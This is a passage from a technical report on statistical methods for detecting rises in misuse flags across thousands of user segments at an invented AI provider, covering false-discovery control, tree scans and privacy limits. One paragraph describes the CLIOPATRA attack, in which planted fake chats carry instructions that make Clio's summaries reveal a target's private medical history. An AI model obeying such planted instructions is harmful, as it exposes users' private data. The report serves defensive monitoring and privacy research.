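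The proof doesn't require the series to be independent. This matters for a provider whose segments overlap. For example, a rise among free accounts in Brazil asking for marketing copy raises eight series. If all eight have strong evidence, e-d-BH reports them at an eighth of the usual threshold. But an unrelated ninth series then needs only a ninth of the usual evidence to be reported. The FDR limit still holds, because one false report in nine is a small share, though the team may spend two hours on a segment where nothing happened.

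### What the correction costs

Dividing the permitted error among K series raises each one's CUSUM threshold by ln K on the logarithmic scale. The invented provider has 5,166 series, so the increase is about 8.5. With α at 0.001 a day, the threshold is 15.5 for each series, compared with 6.9 for a single series monitored alone. When a series doubles from 1 flag a day to 2, the evidence grows by 0.386 a day, so the formula gives a delay of about 40 days instead of 18.

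Both figures are too high, as before. Bourke's exact figure for the uncorrected chart is 11.5 days. But the formula overestimates both delays by about the same amount, so the difference of 22 days is reliable, and the corrected chart should take about 34 days. The same adjustment gives approximate delays for other series:

| Rise in flags a day | Delay in days, one false alarm per 1,000 days on each chart | Delay in days, one per 1,000 days on all charts together |
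|---|---|---|
| 100 to 120 (all traffic) | 3.5 | 8 |
| 100 to 110 (all traffic) | 11 | 28 |
| 2.5 to 5 (one prompt category) | 5.5 | 14 |
| 1 to 2 | 11.5 | 34 |
| 0.025 to 0.25 (smallest segments) | 12 | 36 |
| 0.025 to 0.05 (smallest segments) | 150 | about 1,000 |

For most series, the delay doubles or triples while false alarms become about 5,000 times rarer. That seems a good trade for a provider that would otherwise get five false alarms a day. But in the smallest segments, a doubling of misuse would go unnoticed for nearly three years.

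Few providers need to be that strict. If the team accepts two false alarms a week, α is 2/7 a day and the e-d-Bonferroni threshold is about 18,000 instead of 5.2 million. The correction then delays detection of a doubling from 1 flag a day by 7.5 days instead of 22. The choice of false-alarm budget therefore matters more here than the choice between the two rules, at least while only one series has changed.

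Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that, for independent, normally distributed series, both of their rules have the shortest worst-case delay, to a first approximation, of any procedure with the same limit on FDR over patience. This is because evidence from other series can't show that a particular one has changed. However, the theorem holds K fixed while α shrinks towards zero, so its approximation includes ln(1/α) but omits ln K. For the invented provider, ln(1/α) is 6.9 and ln K is 8.5, so the omitted term is the larger one.

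### Results on simulated series

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared their rules on 100 independent series of normally distributed data over 400 periods. In some runs nothing changed, while in others either 10 or 50 series rose by half a standard deviation from period 101. They ran each setting 4,000 times and recorded how long each method took to list 80% of the changed series at once. The uncorrected charts were Shiryaev–Roberts charts with a threshold of 8,000, which accounts for the 400 periods but not the 100 series.

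| Method | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Periods to find 80% of 10 changed series | Periods to find 80% of 50 changed series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected charts | 97.0% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |

Each uncorrected chart had about a 3.4% chance of a false alarm over the 400 periods, so at least one false alarm among 100 charts was nearly certain. The delays added by the corrections were close to the calculated values. A half-standard-deviation shift adds 0.125 to the evidence per period, so a correction of ln 100 should add about 37 periods. With ten changes, e-d-Bonferroni took 43 periods longer than the uncorrected charts. Once eight series are on the e-d-BH list, its correction falls to ln(100/8), which should add 20 periods, and e-d-BH took 23 periods longer than the uncorrected charts.

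The advantage of e-d-BH comes almost entirely from finding the remaining changed series after the first one. In a separate set of 3,000 runs with 10 changed series, its first report came 40.8 periods after the change on average, compared with 41.2 for e-d-Bonferroni. With 50 changed series, the figures were 29.3 and 30.0. A provider that usually sees misuse rise in one narrow segment would gain little from e-d-BH, although its longer list of flagged series could help staff see how far a larger rise extends.

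In the experiment closest to flag counts, Dandapanthula and Ramdas used Poisson series in which each period's expected count was a fixed amount plus 0.3 times the previous count. The fixed amount was 0.1 in half the series and 1 in the others, which gives long-run averages of about 0.14 and 1.4 events a period. From period 101, the expected count rose by three-quarters in 10% or 50% of the series. They ran the experiment 1,500 times each with 20, 100 and 500 series, and examined the lists at period 200.

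When nothing had changed, the e-d-BH list at that period contained a false report in at most one run in 1,500. When half the series had changed, e-d-BH found a nearly constant share of them as the number of series grew from 20 to 500. With 10% changed, that share fell modestly, and the share found by e-d-Bonferroni fell more. Every method missed many rises in the quiet series.

This follows from the delay formula. With 100 series, e-d-Bonferroni signals a rise in a series once the evidence for it reaches ln 800,000 = 13.6. After the rise, evidence grows by about 0.48 per period in a busy series, which reaches the threshold in 28 periods, and by a tenth as much in a quiet one, which takes about 280. At period 200, only 100 periods had passed since the change. The invented provider's smallest segments are even quieter, with a sixth as many flags per day as the quiet series had events per period.

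### Rules for a list on a fixed date

Some rules limit the FDR only on each fixed date, not at the first alarm. One such rule, by Gandy and Lau, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the probability that each series' CUSUM would be at least as high as it is if the series had not changed. The CUSUM of an unchanged series is s or higher on a given day with probability at most e^(−s), so with 5,166 series and a 5% limit, a series that is the only one flagged needs a CUSUM of about 11.5.

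*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* gives another, called SHEREF. It divides each Shiryaev–Roberts value by the number of days monitored, so the result averages at most 1 while nothing has changed. The threshold for a list of r series on day t is then Kt/(qr), where q is the FDR limit. This threshold rises with time, but before day 400 it is lower than the e-d-BH threshold for a 5% limit over 400 days.

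Strict control with an e-process is slower still, especially for late changes. For one series that doubles from 1 flag a day among the provider's 5,166, with a 5% limit over 400 days for e-d-BH and 5% for the others, the delay formula gives roughly:

| Method | Delay after a rise on day 30 | Delay after a rise on day 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Gandy and Lau's rule | 30 days | 30 days |
| SHEREF | 41 days | 45 days |
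| e-d-BH | 45 days | 45 days |
| e-process | 48 days | 59 days |

Gandy and Lau's rule is the fastest, but a large share of its alarms are false if the provider reports as soon as the list has anything on it. Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured the FDR at the rule's first report in the runs with 50 changed series. It was 62% when the change came at period 101 and 82% when it came at period 251, because the longer wait before the change allowed more chances for a false alarm. Dividing the 5% limit by the 400 periods brought the FDR at the first report below 1%, but it also made the rule slower than e-d-BH, with a first report about 38 periods after the change instead of 29.

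SHEREF did much better than its guarantee requires. When nothing changed, it gave a false alarm in 5.9% of the 400-period runs. It took 77 periods to find 80% of ten changed series, eight fewer than e-d-BH. Its formal guarantee still excludes the first alarm, but the practical difference looks small for a team that restarts its charts every year or so.

Gandy and Lau also assume that the series are independent, but overlapping segments are not. Hankin and Bartroff (2024), in *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence*, explain that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can exceed its FDR limit by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K in the worst case, where K is the number of series. For 5,166 series this factor is about 9, so the FDR could reach 46% under a 5% limit. The original limit still holds under certain kinds of positive dependence. Overlapping segments tend to rise together,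 so the provider's situation is probably closer to this case than to the worst one.

Hankin and Bartroff give a sequential procedure that limits false alarms however the data streams depend on one another, and apply it to reports of drug side effects in Britain's Yellow Card database. In simulations, it needed 45–65% fewer observations on average than comparable tests with a fixed sample size. But it tests whether a rate is high, not whether it has recently risen, so a provider would need a different method to detect changes.

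Rules that allow for any dependence have to be cautious. The SHEREF paper simulated 100 active sensors over 30 periods, replacing each one after its detection. When the sensors shared a common source of noise, such a rule had an FDR of only 1.3% on the worst date, against a limit of 10%. A variant that assumes positive dependence between series and independence over time had an FDR of 8.1% and roughly halved the total time that changed sensors went undetected, from 466 to 238 sensor-periods. A provider that can establish how its segments depend on one another could therefore detect rises sooner, but a popular jailbreak that lasts several days would violate the assumption of independence over time.

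### Using a guess about how often misuse rises

*A False Discovery Rate Oriented Approach to Parallel Sequential Change Detection Problems* (Chen, Zhang and Poor, 2020) uses a prior, a probability distribution for when each series will change, if it ever does. After each observation, the method updates the odds that the series has already changed. Its thresholds fall as the list gets longer, much like those of e-d-BH. The paper's example is a set of radio channels in which licensed users may start transmitting at any time.

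Chen and colleagues prove that as the number of series, K, grows, the average delay stays bounded under an FDR limit but grows with ln K under a Bonferroni rule. The bound depends on a fixed share of the series changing. In their basic simulation, 80% of series changed, after about ten periods on average. Their formula replaces ln K with the logarithm of one over the share that changes. If 5 of the provider's 5,166 series change, this term is 6.9 instead of 8.5, so a doubling from 1 flag a day is detected about four days sooner.

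Lu, Chen and Li (2022), in *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures*, start with the most suspicious series and report as many as they can while keeping the average probability of being unchanged within a limit. Suppose the four most suspicious series have probabilities of 1%, 3%, 8% and 12% of being unchanged. The running averages are 1%, 2%, 4% and 6%, so a 5% limit allows the first three to be reported. With 100 series, the rule of Chen and colleagues would require the top series to have at most a 0.05% probability of being unchanged, and would report none of the four.

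In a comparison by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, the prior gave each series a 50% chance of ever changing, with changes occurring after 100 periods on average. When changes followed this pattern, the rule of Lu and colleagues had an FDR of 3.8% and made its first report 26 periods after the first change, compared with 53 for e-d-BH. When no series changed, it gave a false alarm in 95% of runs, because its prior implied that half of them would. The rule of Chen and colleagues gave a false alarm in only 2.9% of these runs. With 50 changed series, it was slightly faster than e-d-BH for changes at period 101 but slower for changes at period 251, when its prior assigned a lower probability to new changes.

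An AI provider could base a prior on its past investigations. If it finds one real rise a month among 5,166 series, the chance that a given series starts to rise on a given day is about 1 in 155,000. The likelihood ratio for that series then has to reach about 3 million before the probability of a change is 95%, which is not far below the e-detector threshold of 5.2 million. If the provider finds ten real rises a week, a ratio of about 69,000 is enough, and the formula's delay for detecting a doubling from 1 flag a day is 29 days, compared with 40 at the e-detector threshold. A prior based on the actual rate of rises therefore already corrects for the number of series, and it saves time only when rises are common.

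Lu and colleagues' method can also limit missed changes instead of false alarms, for instance by keeping the expected share of changed series among the unreported ones below 1%. They mention examination boards, which want to retire leaked questions. This approach could suit the most dangerous prompt categories, where a provider may accept as many false alarms as are needed to meet the limit. The theory is also stronger for this goal. If all series share one distribution before a change and another after it, their rule keeps the most unchanged series in use at every time. For limits on false reports, they give an example in which no rule is best at all times.

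The methods differ mainly in what they guarantee and what they need to know:

| Method | What it limits | Main assumptions beyond a correct baseline | False alarm within 400 periods when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | FDR over patience, for any reporting rule | Baseline holds given the past of all series | about 3% |
| e-d-Bonferroni | PFER over patience, for any reporting rule | Same as e-d-BH | about 3% |
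| SHEREF | FDR on each fixed date | Same as e-d-BH | about 6% |
| Gandy and Lau | FDR on each fixed date | Independent series | 91% |
| Chen and colleagues | FDR, averaged over the prior | Independent series and a correct prior | 3% |
| Lu and colleagues | FDR at each step, averaged over the prior | Independent series and a correct prior | 95% |
| e-processes | FDR, for any reporting rule | Same as e-d-BH | at most 5% by design |

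### Wrong baselines, dependence and misuse that comes back

All of these rules have to be tuned to a particular raised rate, but a wrong guess doesn't invalidate an e-detector. L averages 1 at the baseline whatever raised rate the provider chooses, so a poor choice only causes delay. The provider can also average three e-detectors tuned to different rises. The average is still an e-detector, and it needs at most ln 3 = 1.1 in extra evidence, which takes about three days to accumulate if the rate doubles from 1 flag a day. Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave open how much longer detection takes when the provider has to estimate the new rate from the data.

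A wrong baseline is much more serious. If the total really averages 105 flags a day and the provider believes 100, a ratio tuned to a 20% rise averages 2.7 instead of 1, so the bets grow on average by a factor of 2.7 every day even when nothing has changed. In a series that averages 1.05 flags a day instead of 1, an e-detector tuned to a doubling averages about 3,000 after 100 days, when it should average 100. The guarantee no longer applies, although actual false alarms may not increase as much as these averages suggest, because a few enormous values dominate the averages.

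Overdispersion also breaks the guarantee, even when the average is right. If the total follows a negative binomial distribution with twice the Poisson variance, the same ratio averages about 10. A provider that knows how overdispersed the counts are can restore the guarantee by using negative binomial probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas also tested an e-detector that needs far less knowledge of the data. It multiplies its value by 1.5 when an observation is above zero and by 0.5 when it is below, which is a fair bet for any distribution symmetric around zero. On 100 series with frequent extreme values, 20 of which changed, it eventually found nearly all the changes and kept the FDR well below 5%. For flags, the provider could multiply by 1.5 on days above the usual median and by 0.5 on other days, so an occasional huge count would have little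 effect. However, the corrected delay for a rise from 100 to 120 flags a day would increase from 8 days to about 42.

Even that version requires the bet to be fair given all earlier data from every series. Overlap between segments on the same day causes no difficulty. But if spam campaigns usually reach Brazil a day after Portugal, Brazil's expected count is above its baseline after a busy day in Portugal, and a bet on Brazil is no longer fair to someone who can see both charts. The same happens within one series if busy days follow each other. In the Poisson experiment, a count of 5 in a busy series raised the next period's expected count to 2.5. The charts allowed for this because they used the exact formula. A chart that assumed a constant average of 1.4 would have used a ratio that averages 2.2 after such a count.

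Misuse that stops and returns causes a different problem, because the guarantees for e-detectors allow only one change per series. If misuse raises a series from 1 flag a day to 2 for 60 days before a ban ends it, the evidence climbs to about 23, above the threshold of 15.5. After the ban, the evidence falls by about 0.3 a day, so the series stays on the list for another 25 days.

Gandy and Lau's remedy is an upper boundary that stops the sum from climbing too far. In their example, a chart with the boundary stopped signalling six periods after the change ended, while one without it continued for 26. An ordinary chart that restarted after each alarm signalled four times during the change but did not show when it ended. Lau and Gandy (2012) prove in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* that charts with such a boundary are optimal, in a sense they define, for series that switch repeatedly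 between two known distributions. A provider could cap an e-detector in the same way without weakening its guarantee for a first change, because a cap can only lower the values.

Chen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues instead remove a series permanently once they have reported it. That makes sense for a leaked exam question but not for a country or a prompt category, which the provider has to keep watching after a ban. SHEREF lets series leave and new ones join during monitoring, as long as the choice doesn't depend on future data and no more than K series are active at once. A provider could use this to add a prompt category when a new kind of abuse appears. It could probably also re-enter a segment as a new series after each ban, with its evidence reset to zero and a new baseline.

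## Should monitoring start from the total and drill down, or watch every subgroup at once?

A provider could chart only the total and search the segments for the cause after an alarm. This avoids correcting for 5,166 charts, but a rise in one segment barely moves the total.

At the invented provider, free accounts in Brazil average 1 flag a day. If that triples to 3, the total rises from 100 to 102. With an ARL of 1,000 days, the formula ln(ARL)/I gives a detection delay of about 350 days on the chart of the total and 5 days on a chart of that segment alone. Correcting the segment's chart for all 5,166 series raises its delay to 12 days. The finer estimate for the total is about 110 days, which is still roughly ten times the delay on the corrected segment chart.

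Even 110 days is optimistic, because a chart tuned to a 2% rise can't tolerate a baseline that is just 1% too low. The provider would need about 10,000 flags, or 100 days of unchanged traffic, to bring the baseline's standard error down to 1%.

Now suppose that the two extra flags a day all come from free accounts in Brazil asking for marketing copy. Eight series contain those conversations, and each rises by 2 flags a day. With every chart corrected for 5,166 series, the finer estimates are roughly:

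| Series | Flags a day, before and after | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 to 102 | 540 |
| Free accounts | 20 to 22 | 125 |
| Brazil | 5 to 7 | 38 |
| Marketing copy | 2.5 to 4.5 | 21 |
| Free accounts in Brazil | 1 to 3 | 11 |
| Free accounts asking for marketing copy | 0.5 to 2.5 | 7 |
| Brazil, marketing copy | 0.125 to 2.125 | 4 |
| All three together | 0.025 to 2.025 | 3 |

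For a small rise of d flags a day on a baseline of a, I is about d²/(2a), so the delay in detecting a given rise is proportional to the baseline. Correcting for 5,166 series only multiplies the delay by about 2.2 (15.5/6.9). By this estimate, a corrected chart of the affected segment detects the rise sooner than an uncorrected chart of the total if the segment normally produces less than about 45% of all flags.

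The smallest segment does best in this example because its flags rise 81-fold. Smaller rises in segments of this size are very hard to detect, because about 3,900 of the 4,000 smallest segments have no flags on an ordinary day. After correction, a doubling in one of them takes years to detect, though a hundredfold rise takes only two or three days. If misuse doubled everywhere at once, the chart of the total would raise an alarm on the first day, long before the chart of any of these segments.

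So the provider needs charts at every level. Doubling the number of series adds only ln 2 = 0.69 to each threshold, which delays detection of the rise from 1 flag to 3 by about half a day. Watching all levels at once seems the better default, and staff can then drill down to explain an alarm. If they look at segments only after an alarm on the total, they will miss most narrow rises for months.

### Global alarms

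Charts at every level can still miss a small rise spread across unrelated segments. For example, a jailbreak that circulates in a private chat group might slightly increase flags in thirty small segments that have no country, account type or category in common. None of the thirty has enough evidence alone to trigger an alarm, and no larger segment groups them together. A global detector pools evidence from all the series and can signal that something has changed, but it doesn't identify which series changed.

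The simplest version adds up the CUSUMs of all the series and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, showed that, as false alarms become very rare, this comes close to the shortest possible delay for every combination of affected series. In practice, the unaffected series add a lot of noise. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduce it by assuming that only a fraction p₀ of the series has changed. If ℓ is the evidence in one series for a change on a given day, that series contributes

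ln(1 − p₀ + p₀e^ℓ)

to the sum, and the detector uses the start day that gives the largest sum. With p₀ = 0.1, a series with evidence of 10 contributes 7.7, but a series with evidence of 1 contributes only 0.16. A thousand slightly noisy series therefore do much less to hide a few strong ones.

Chan (2017), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, modified this rule and proved that it reaches the best possible delay for normal data as the number of series grows. Chan's simulations with 10,000 series used a rise of one standard deviation and an ARL of 5,000 periods. The delays in periods were:

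| Series that changed | Alarm on the strongest single series | Mei's sum | Chan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7 | 246.5 | 37.7 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 46.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Pooling makes detection slower when one series changes and much faster when a hundred do. In Chan's theory, the shortest possible detection delay depends on how many series change. When few do, the delay is roughly inversely proportional to their number. In a middle range, it grows with the logarithm of the number of series monitored, and when enough series change, one period is enough to detect the change. For 5,166 independent series and an ARL of 1,000 days, the boundaries between these three ranges would be very roughly 7 and 190 changed series.

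Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared global detectors with e-d-BH, the rule that lowers its threshold as its list of changed series grows. They simulated 50 series, set every method to an ARL of about 1,000 periods, and raised some series by 0.4 standard deviations. These are the average delays to the first alarm:

| Method | 5 series changed | 25 series changed |
|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 43.6 | 26.8 |
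| Mei's sum | 37.2 | 8.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund's mixture | 33.9 | 9.1 |
| Chan's rule, CUSUM version | 43.7 | 8.8 |

A global alarm can come sooner because all 25 series count as evidence that something has changed. To name Brazil, a method needs evidence from Brazil itself, which rises in the 24 other countries don't provide. The comparison slightly favors two of the global methods, the mixture and Chan's rule. In the setting with 25 changes, each had about a 9% chance of an alarm before the change, compared with about 3% for the others, even though their ARLs were similar.

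Mei's sum does not assume that all the changes start together, which suits a jailbreak that spreads from one group of users to the next. Chan tested staggered changes by having one more series change in each period. Chan's rule detected rises of one standard deviation slightly sooner, in 10.4 to 10.9 periods compared with 11.9 for Mei's sum. For rises half that size, the two were about level.

The hypothetical provider should pool only its 4,000 smallest segments, because pooling all 5,166 series would count each flag eight times. These simulations also used independent, normally distributed data, which is very different from the data in a segment with one flag every 40 days. A news story that slightly raises the counts in every segment would also set off a global detector. Such a detector seems worth running as a supplement, but its alarm wouldn't show staff which of the 4,000 segments to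 check.

### Why the worst-looking segment is weak evidence

When an alarm doesn't show which segment rose, the natural next step is to sort the segments by how unusual they look and test the most unusual one. An ordinary test will overstate the evidence for a rise if staff run it on the same data they used for sorting.

A prompt category at the invented provider averages 17.5 flags a week. A particular category has about a 2% chance of reaching 27 flags by chance alone, which many analysts would call significant. But with 40 categories, at least one reaches 27 in 57% of ordinary weeks. Among the 4,000 smallest segments, about three get three or more flags in a typical week, even though three flags is 17 times the average for these segments and any particular segment has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting that many.

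A false alarm on the total makes this worse. If the total reaches 131 flags by chance, the average category has 3.3 flags that day instead of 2.5. Many segments then look high, and one is bound to look very high. Staff can reduce this effect by testing each segment's share of the flags instead of its count, but they still have to correct for the number of segments they looked at.

After picking free accounts in Brazil from last week's flags, staff can avoid this problem by testing that single hypothesis on this week's flags alone. If the segment's flags have really tripled, the likelihood ratio takes two or three days to reach 20 to 1. If they haven't changed, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level.

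A provider could build its whole system this way, running all 5,166 charts without correction and sending every alarm, including roughly five false ones a day, to an automatic second test on later data. About two false alarms a week would pass that test. Detecting the tripling would take about 7 days, including the second test. Charts corrected in advance to allow two false alarms a week would also take about 7 days, so the second test saves no time, and it can't confirm a burst that ends before enough later data arrives.

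Instead of waiting, staff could split the accounts at random, using one half to choose the segment and the other to test it. This catches short bursts but halves the counts, which roughly doubles the delay. Splitting by account rather than by conversation keeps one busy script from appearing in both halves.

### Testing down a tree

Yekutieli (2008), in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology*, proposed a formal version of drill-down. The analyst tests the hypothesis at the top of a tree and, if it is significant, tests its branches as a family with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst then tests the branches of each significant branch, stopping where nothing is significant. Most branches are never tested, so they need no correction.

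For the invented provider, this search would usually stop at the total. If flags from free accounts in Brazil rise from 7 to 21 a week, the total rises from 700 to 714, and a test of the total at the 5% level has about a 13% chance of being significant. A direct test of the segment, with a Bonferroni correction for all 5,166 series, has about a 44% chance of finding the rise that week. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) describes this dilution of signals near the top of the tree as a problem for all hierarchical methods.

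The same work offers an alternative, Focused BH, which helps when segments overlap. In the earlier list, eight series showed the same real rise and two were false alarms. If staff merge the eight into the most specific one, the share of false alarms goes from two in ten to two in three. Focused BH tests every series but sets its threshold by the number of reports left after merging, which is three here. In the simulations, Yekutieli's method found more real effects when they were concentrated in one part of the tree, and Focused BH found more when they were spread out.

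Merging overlapping reports only removes entries from the list, so it can't increase the number of false reports, and a limit on that number still holds. This is a practical reason to prefer a weekly false-alarm budget to an FDR limit, because a review team will merge overlapping reports even if the statisticians didn't intend it.

Other successors change the error rate or the assumptions. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017) limits the average share of alarms that are false separately at each level, so countries and smaller segments would each have their own guarantee. Its published version, *Hypotheses on a tree* (2021), notes that Yekutieli's guarantee relies on very strong independence assumptions, which a tree of overlapping counts would not satisfy. *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016) gives methods for several kinds of dependence,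 and *A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses* (2019) starts with the smallest groups and works up. All of these methods test a fixed set of data, so a provider that ran them every week would still have to account for the repeated testing.

### Scanning the whole tree at once

Health agencies that look for unexpected vaccine side effects have the same problem as the provider, because diagnoses form a tree and nobody knows which branch will see a rise in cases. Many of them use the tree-based scan statistic, which searches all the branches together and corrects once for the whole search. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, found 44 studies of the method, 16 of which applied it to vaccine safety.

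New York City's health department runs a version that also searches over time, and Greene, Latash and colleagues (2025), in *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data*, describe how it works. The tree is the family tree of Covid variants, and each week the software goes through these steps:

1. For every variant, together with its descendants, it counts the cases in the last 14 days, the last 15, and so on up to 28.
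2. It calculates how many cases to expect if the variant's share of all cases had stayed constant.
3. It scores each combination of variant and period with a likelihood ratio and keeps the highest score.
4. It shuffles the dates among the cases, repeats the whole search, and records the highest score from the shuffled data. It can do this up to 999,999 times.
5. It ranks the real score among the shuffled ones to get a probability, and converts that into a recurrence interval, the time in which weekly searches would produce one such result by chance.

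The score is close to x ln(x/e) − (x − e), where x is the observed count and e the expected one. This is the CUSUM's log-likelihood ratio with the raised rate set to the value that best fits the data. On 22 June 2023, the variant EG.5.1 had 11 cases against the software's expected count of 2.5, giving a score of 7.9 and a recurrence interval of 35 years. The World Health Organization named it a variant of interest seven weeks later. The search covered 200 branches and took just over four minutes.

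The shuffling corrects for the overlap between branches and periods because every shuffled search has the same overlaps. A scan can therefore use a lower threshold than Bonferroni, which treats eight overlapping series as eight separate chances of a false alarm. The software also lets a branch have several parents. The provider would need this because marketing requests from free accounts in Brazil belong under three pairs: marketing requests from free accounts, marketing requests from Brazil, and requests from free accounts in Brazil.

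The minimum recurrence interval for investigating a cluster determines how many false alarms to expect. The department investigated any salmonella cluster with an interval of at least 100 days, so it should expect three or four chance clusters a year. In the first year it found 17. Two came from duplicate samples of the same patient, and staff never found the source of seven others, some of which may have occurred by chance.

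Both of these problems would be worse in AI logs. Several of the salmonella clusters had only two cases, and at that size one duplicated patient is enough to cause a signal. One user with two flags would have the same effect. Shuffling also scatters a script's sixty flags over the whole study period, so the burst looks far more unusual than it should. The provider could count each account once to reduce this.

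The New York scan compares shares of cases, so it doesn't detect a rise that affects every branch equally. That is helpful if a new classifier flags 20% more of everything. But the scan would also miss a general rise in misuse, so it can't replace a chart of the total.

Weekly scans repeat the test, and the recurrence interval accounts for this only on average. Li and colleagues count only one vaccine study that used a sequential version with a formal correction for repeated looks. That study examined records of about a million shingles vaccine doses at five points in time, and the only signals were for unspecified reactions to immunisation, probably symptoms such as fever and fatigue.

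### Combinations that are not on the tree

A scam aimed at Portuguese speakers might raise flags in Brazil, Portugal and Angola, but no branch of the provider's hierarchy groups those countries together. A subset scan searches arbitrary groups of countries, account types and categories. The invented provider has about 36 billion billion such groups, far too many to check one by one.

The statistician Daniel Neill found a shortcut for scores like the one above. The analyst sorts the countries by the ratio of observed to expected flags, and the best group must be the first one, the first two, the first three, or so on down the list. With 20 countries there are 20 groups to check instead of about a million. Suppose four countries each expect 35 flags a week:

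| Country added | Flags | Group total | Group expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 52 | 52 | 35 | 3.6 |
| Portugal | 47 | 99 | 70 | 5.3 |
| Angola | 36 | 135 | 105 | 3.9 |
| France | 30 | 165 | 140 | 2.1 |

Brazil and Portugal together score highest. To search across several attributes, the software finds the best countries for a given set of account types and categories, then the best account types for those countries, and so on until the score stops rising. The search can stop at a group that isn't the best one, so the software repeats it from several random starting points.

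Searching more groups requires stronger evidence for an alarm. A Bonferroni correction for every possible group would add 45 to the threshold, compared with 8.5 for the provider's 5,166 series. The increase actually needed is much smaller because most groups overlap heavily, and simulations of unchanged data can measure it. Even so, a subset scan will detect a rise in one ordinary segment later than a chart of that segment would. A subset scan is most useful to staff who already have an alarm and want to know how far the rise extends.

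### When the categories change

All of these methods need a stable list of segments. The Sentinel Initiative's *TreeScan Basics*, a guide from the US system for monitoring drug safety, says the analyst has to specify the tree in advance. Countries and account types rarely change, but clusters of prompts change whenever somebody reruns the clustering.

Suppose a new clustering run moves 500 conversations a day about computer security, with a flag rate of 0.5%, into a marketing category that had 2,500 conversations a day at 0.1%. The category now has 5 flags in 3,000 conversations, so its flag rate has risen by two-thirds even though users' behavior hasn't changed. A chart that spans the date of the new clustering will show this as a rise in misuse.

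Greene and colleagues had a similar problem with virus names. In October 2022, an update to the naming software moved some cases into a group of variants called BQ. The next scan signalled two BQ variants with the longest recurrence interval it could report, 19,231 years. Both had been in the city for more than a month, but the scan couldn't detect them while their cases had other names. A provider could similarly miss a new kind of fraud while its cases are labelled as something else.

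A new category has no baseline. If the provider assumes zero, the first few flags look extraordinary. Li and colleagues describe simulations in which zero background counts in small samples led to inaccurate alerts and too many false alarms. If the provider waits to collect data, a category with 2.5 flags a day takes 40 days to reach the 100 flags that give a standard error of 10%. If the category is new because the abuse is new, the baseline will be built from that abuse, and the chart will treat it as normal.

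The best fix is probably to freeze the cluster centres and assign each new conversation to the nearest one, unless it is far from all of them, in which case it goes in a separate category. A rise in that category suggests that users are doing something the existing clusters don't cover. When the provider draws up a new list of clusters, it can recount stored conversations, as it would after replacing its classifier.

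The New York team also had to deal with new variants that grew until they dominated the results. Once XBB.1.5 had taken over and its share had stabilised, the team restarted its study period so that the variant would not obscure newer ones. An AI provider would need the same kind of manual reset after a successful product launch.

### Privacy limits on small segments

Narrow misuse is easiest to detect in small segments, but counts for small segments also reveal the most about individuals. The simplest protection is to report only segments above a minimum size. With a minimum of 50 conversations, a topic can grow from 10 conversations a day to 49 without appearing in a daily report. If the minimum applies to flagged conversations, free accounts in Brazil take about 17 days to reach it after their flags triple to 3 a day. A chart of exact counts, corrected for all 5,166 series, would have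 raised an alarm by then.

A minimum cluster size is also weak protection against a determined attacker. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack that plants 49 fake chats resembling the target's, so that the real chat brings the cluster up to the minimum of 50 and Clio summarises it. The fake chats also contain instructions that make the summary reveal private details. In tests on a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats, the attack extracted the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the histories it produced were almost always correct.

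Differential privacy adds random noise to guarantee that including or removing one conversation changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Some versions also allow a tiny probability of exceeding that factor. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chatbot logs. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.

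The noise is about the same size in every cluster, so it matters most in small ones. At ε = 1, its standard deviation is about 1.4. That is small compared with the total's ordinary variation of 10 flags a day, but larger than the variation in a segment that averages 1 flag a day.

Overlap makes this much worse, because each conversation appears in eight of the provider's series, so the eight published counts must share one privacy budget. With ε = 1 divided equally among them, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 11 flags. The tripling from 1 flag to 3 would take longer to detect in its own segment's noisy count than in an exact count of the whole service. The provider could instead publish only the 4,000 smallest counts, each with the full ε, and add them up to get the larger ones. But the total would then include the noise from all 4,000 counts, with a standard deviation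 of about 86 flags. Protecting whole users instead of single conversations would require still more noise, since one person can have hundreds of conversations.

The guarantee applies to what leaves the system, so a provider can run its charts on exact counts behind access controls and add noise only to what it publishes. Outside researchers would have to work with the published version. In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot that lets some outside researchers study Claude's usage through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. If such access comes with minimum group sizes or added noise, they could check broad trends but would have little chance of spotting a rise in misuse within a small group.

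## What happened when health services ran such charts on thousands of series?

From 2007, a team in London ran CUSUM charts on about 16,500 series of hospital deaths. England and Wales have also checked weekly counts of thousands of infectious organisms since the early 1990s. Both systems kept alarms rare enough for staff to follow up, and both detected real problems. The share of their alarms that were real is much less clear, mainly because almost nobody investigated the series that raised no alarm.

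### Mortality alerts in English hospitals

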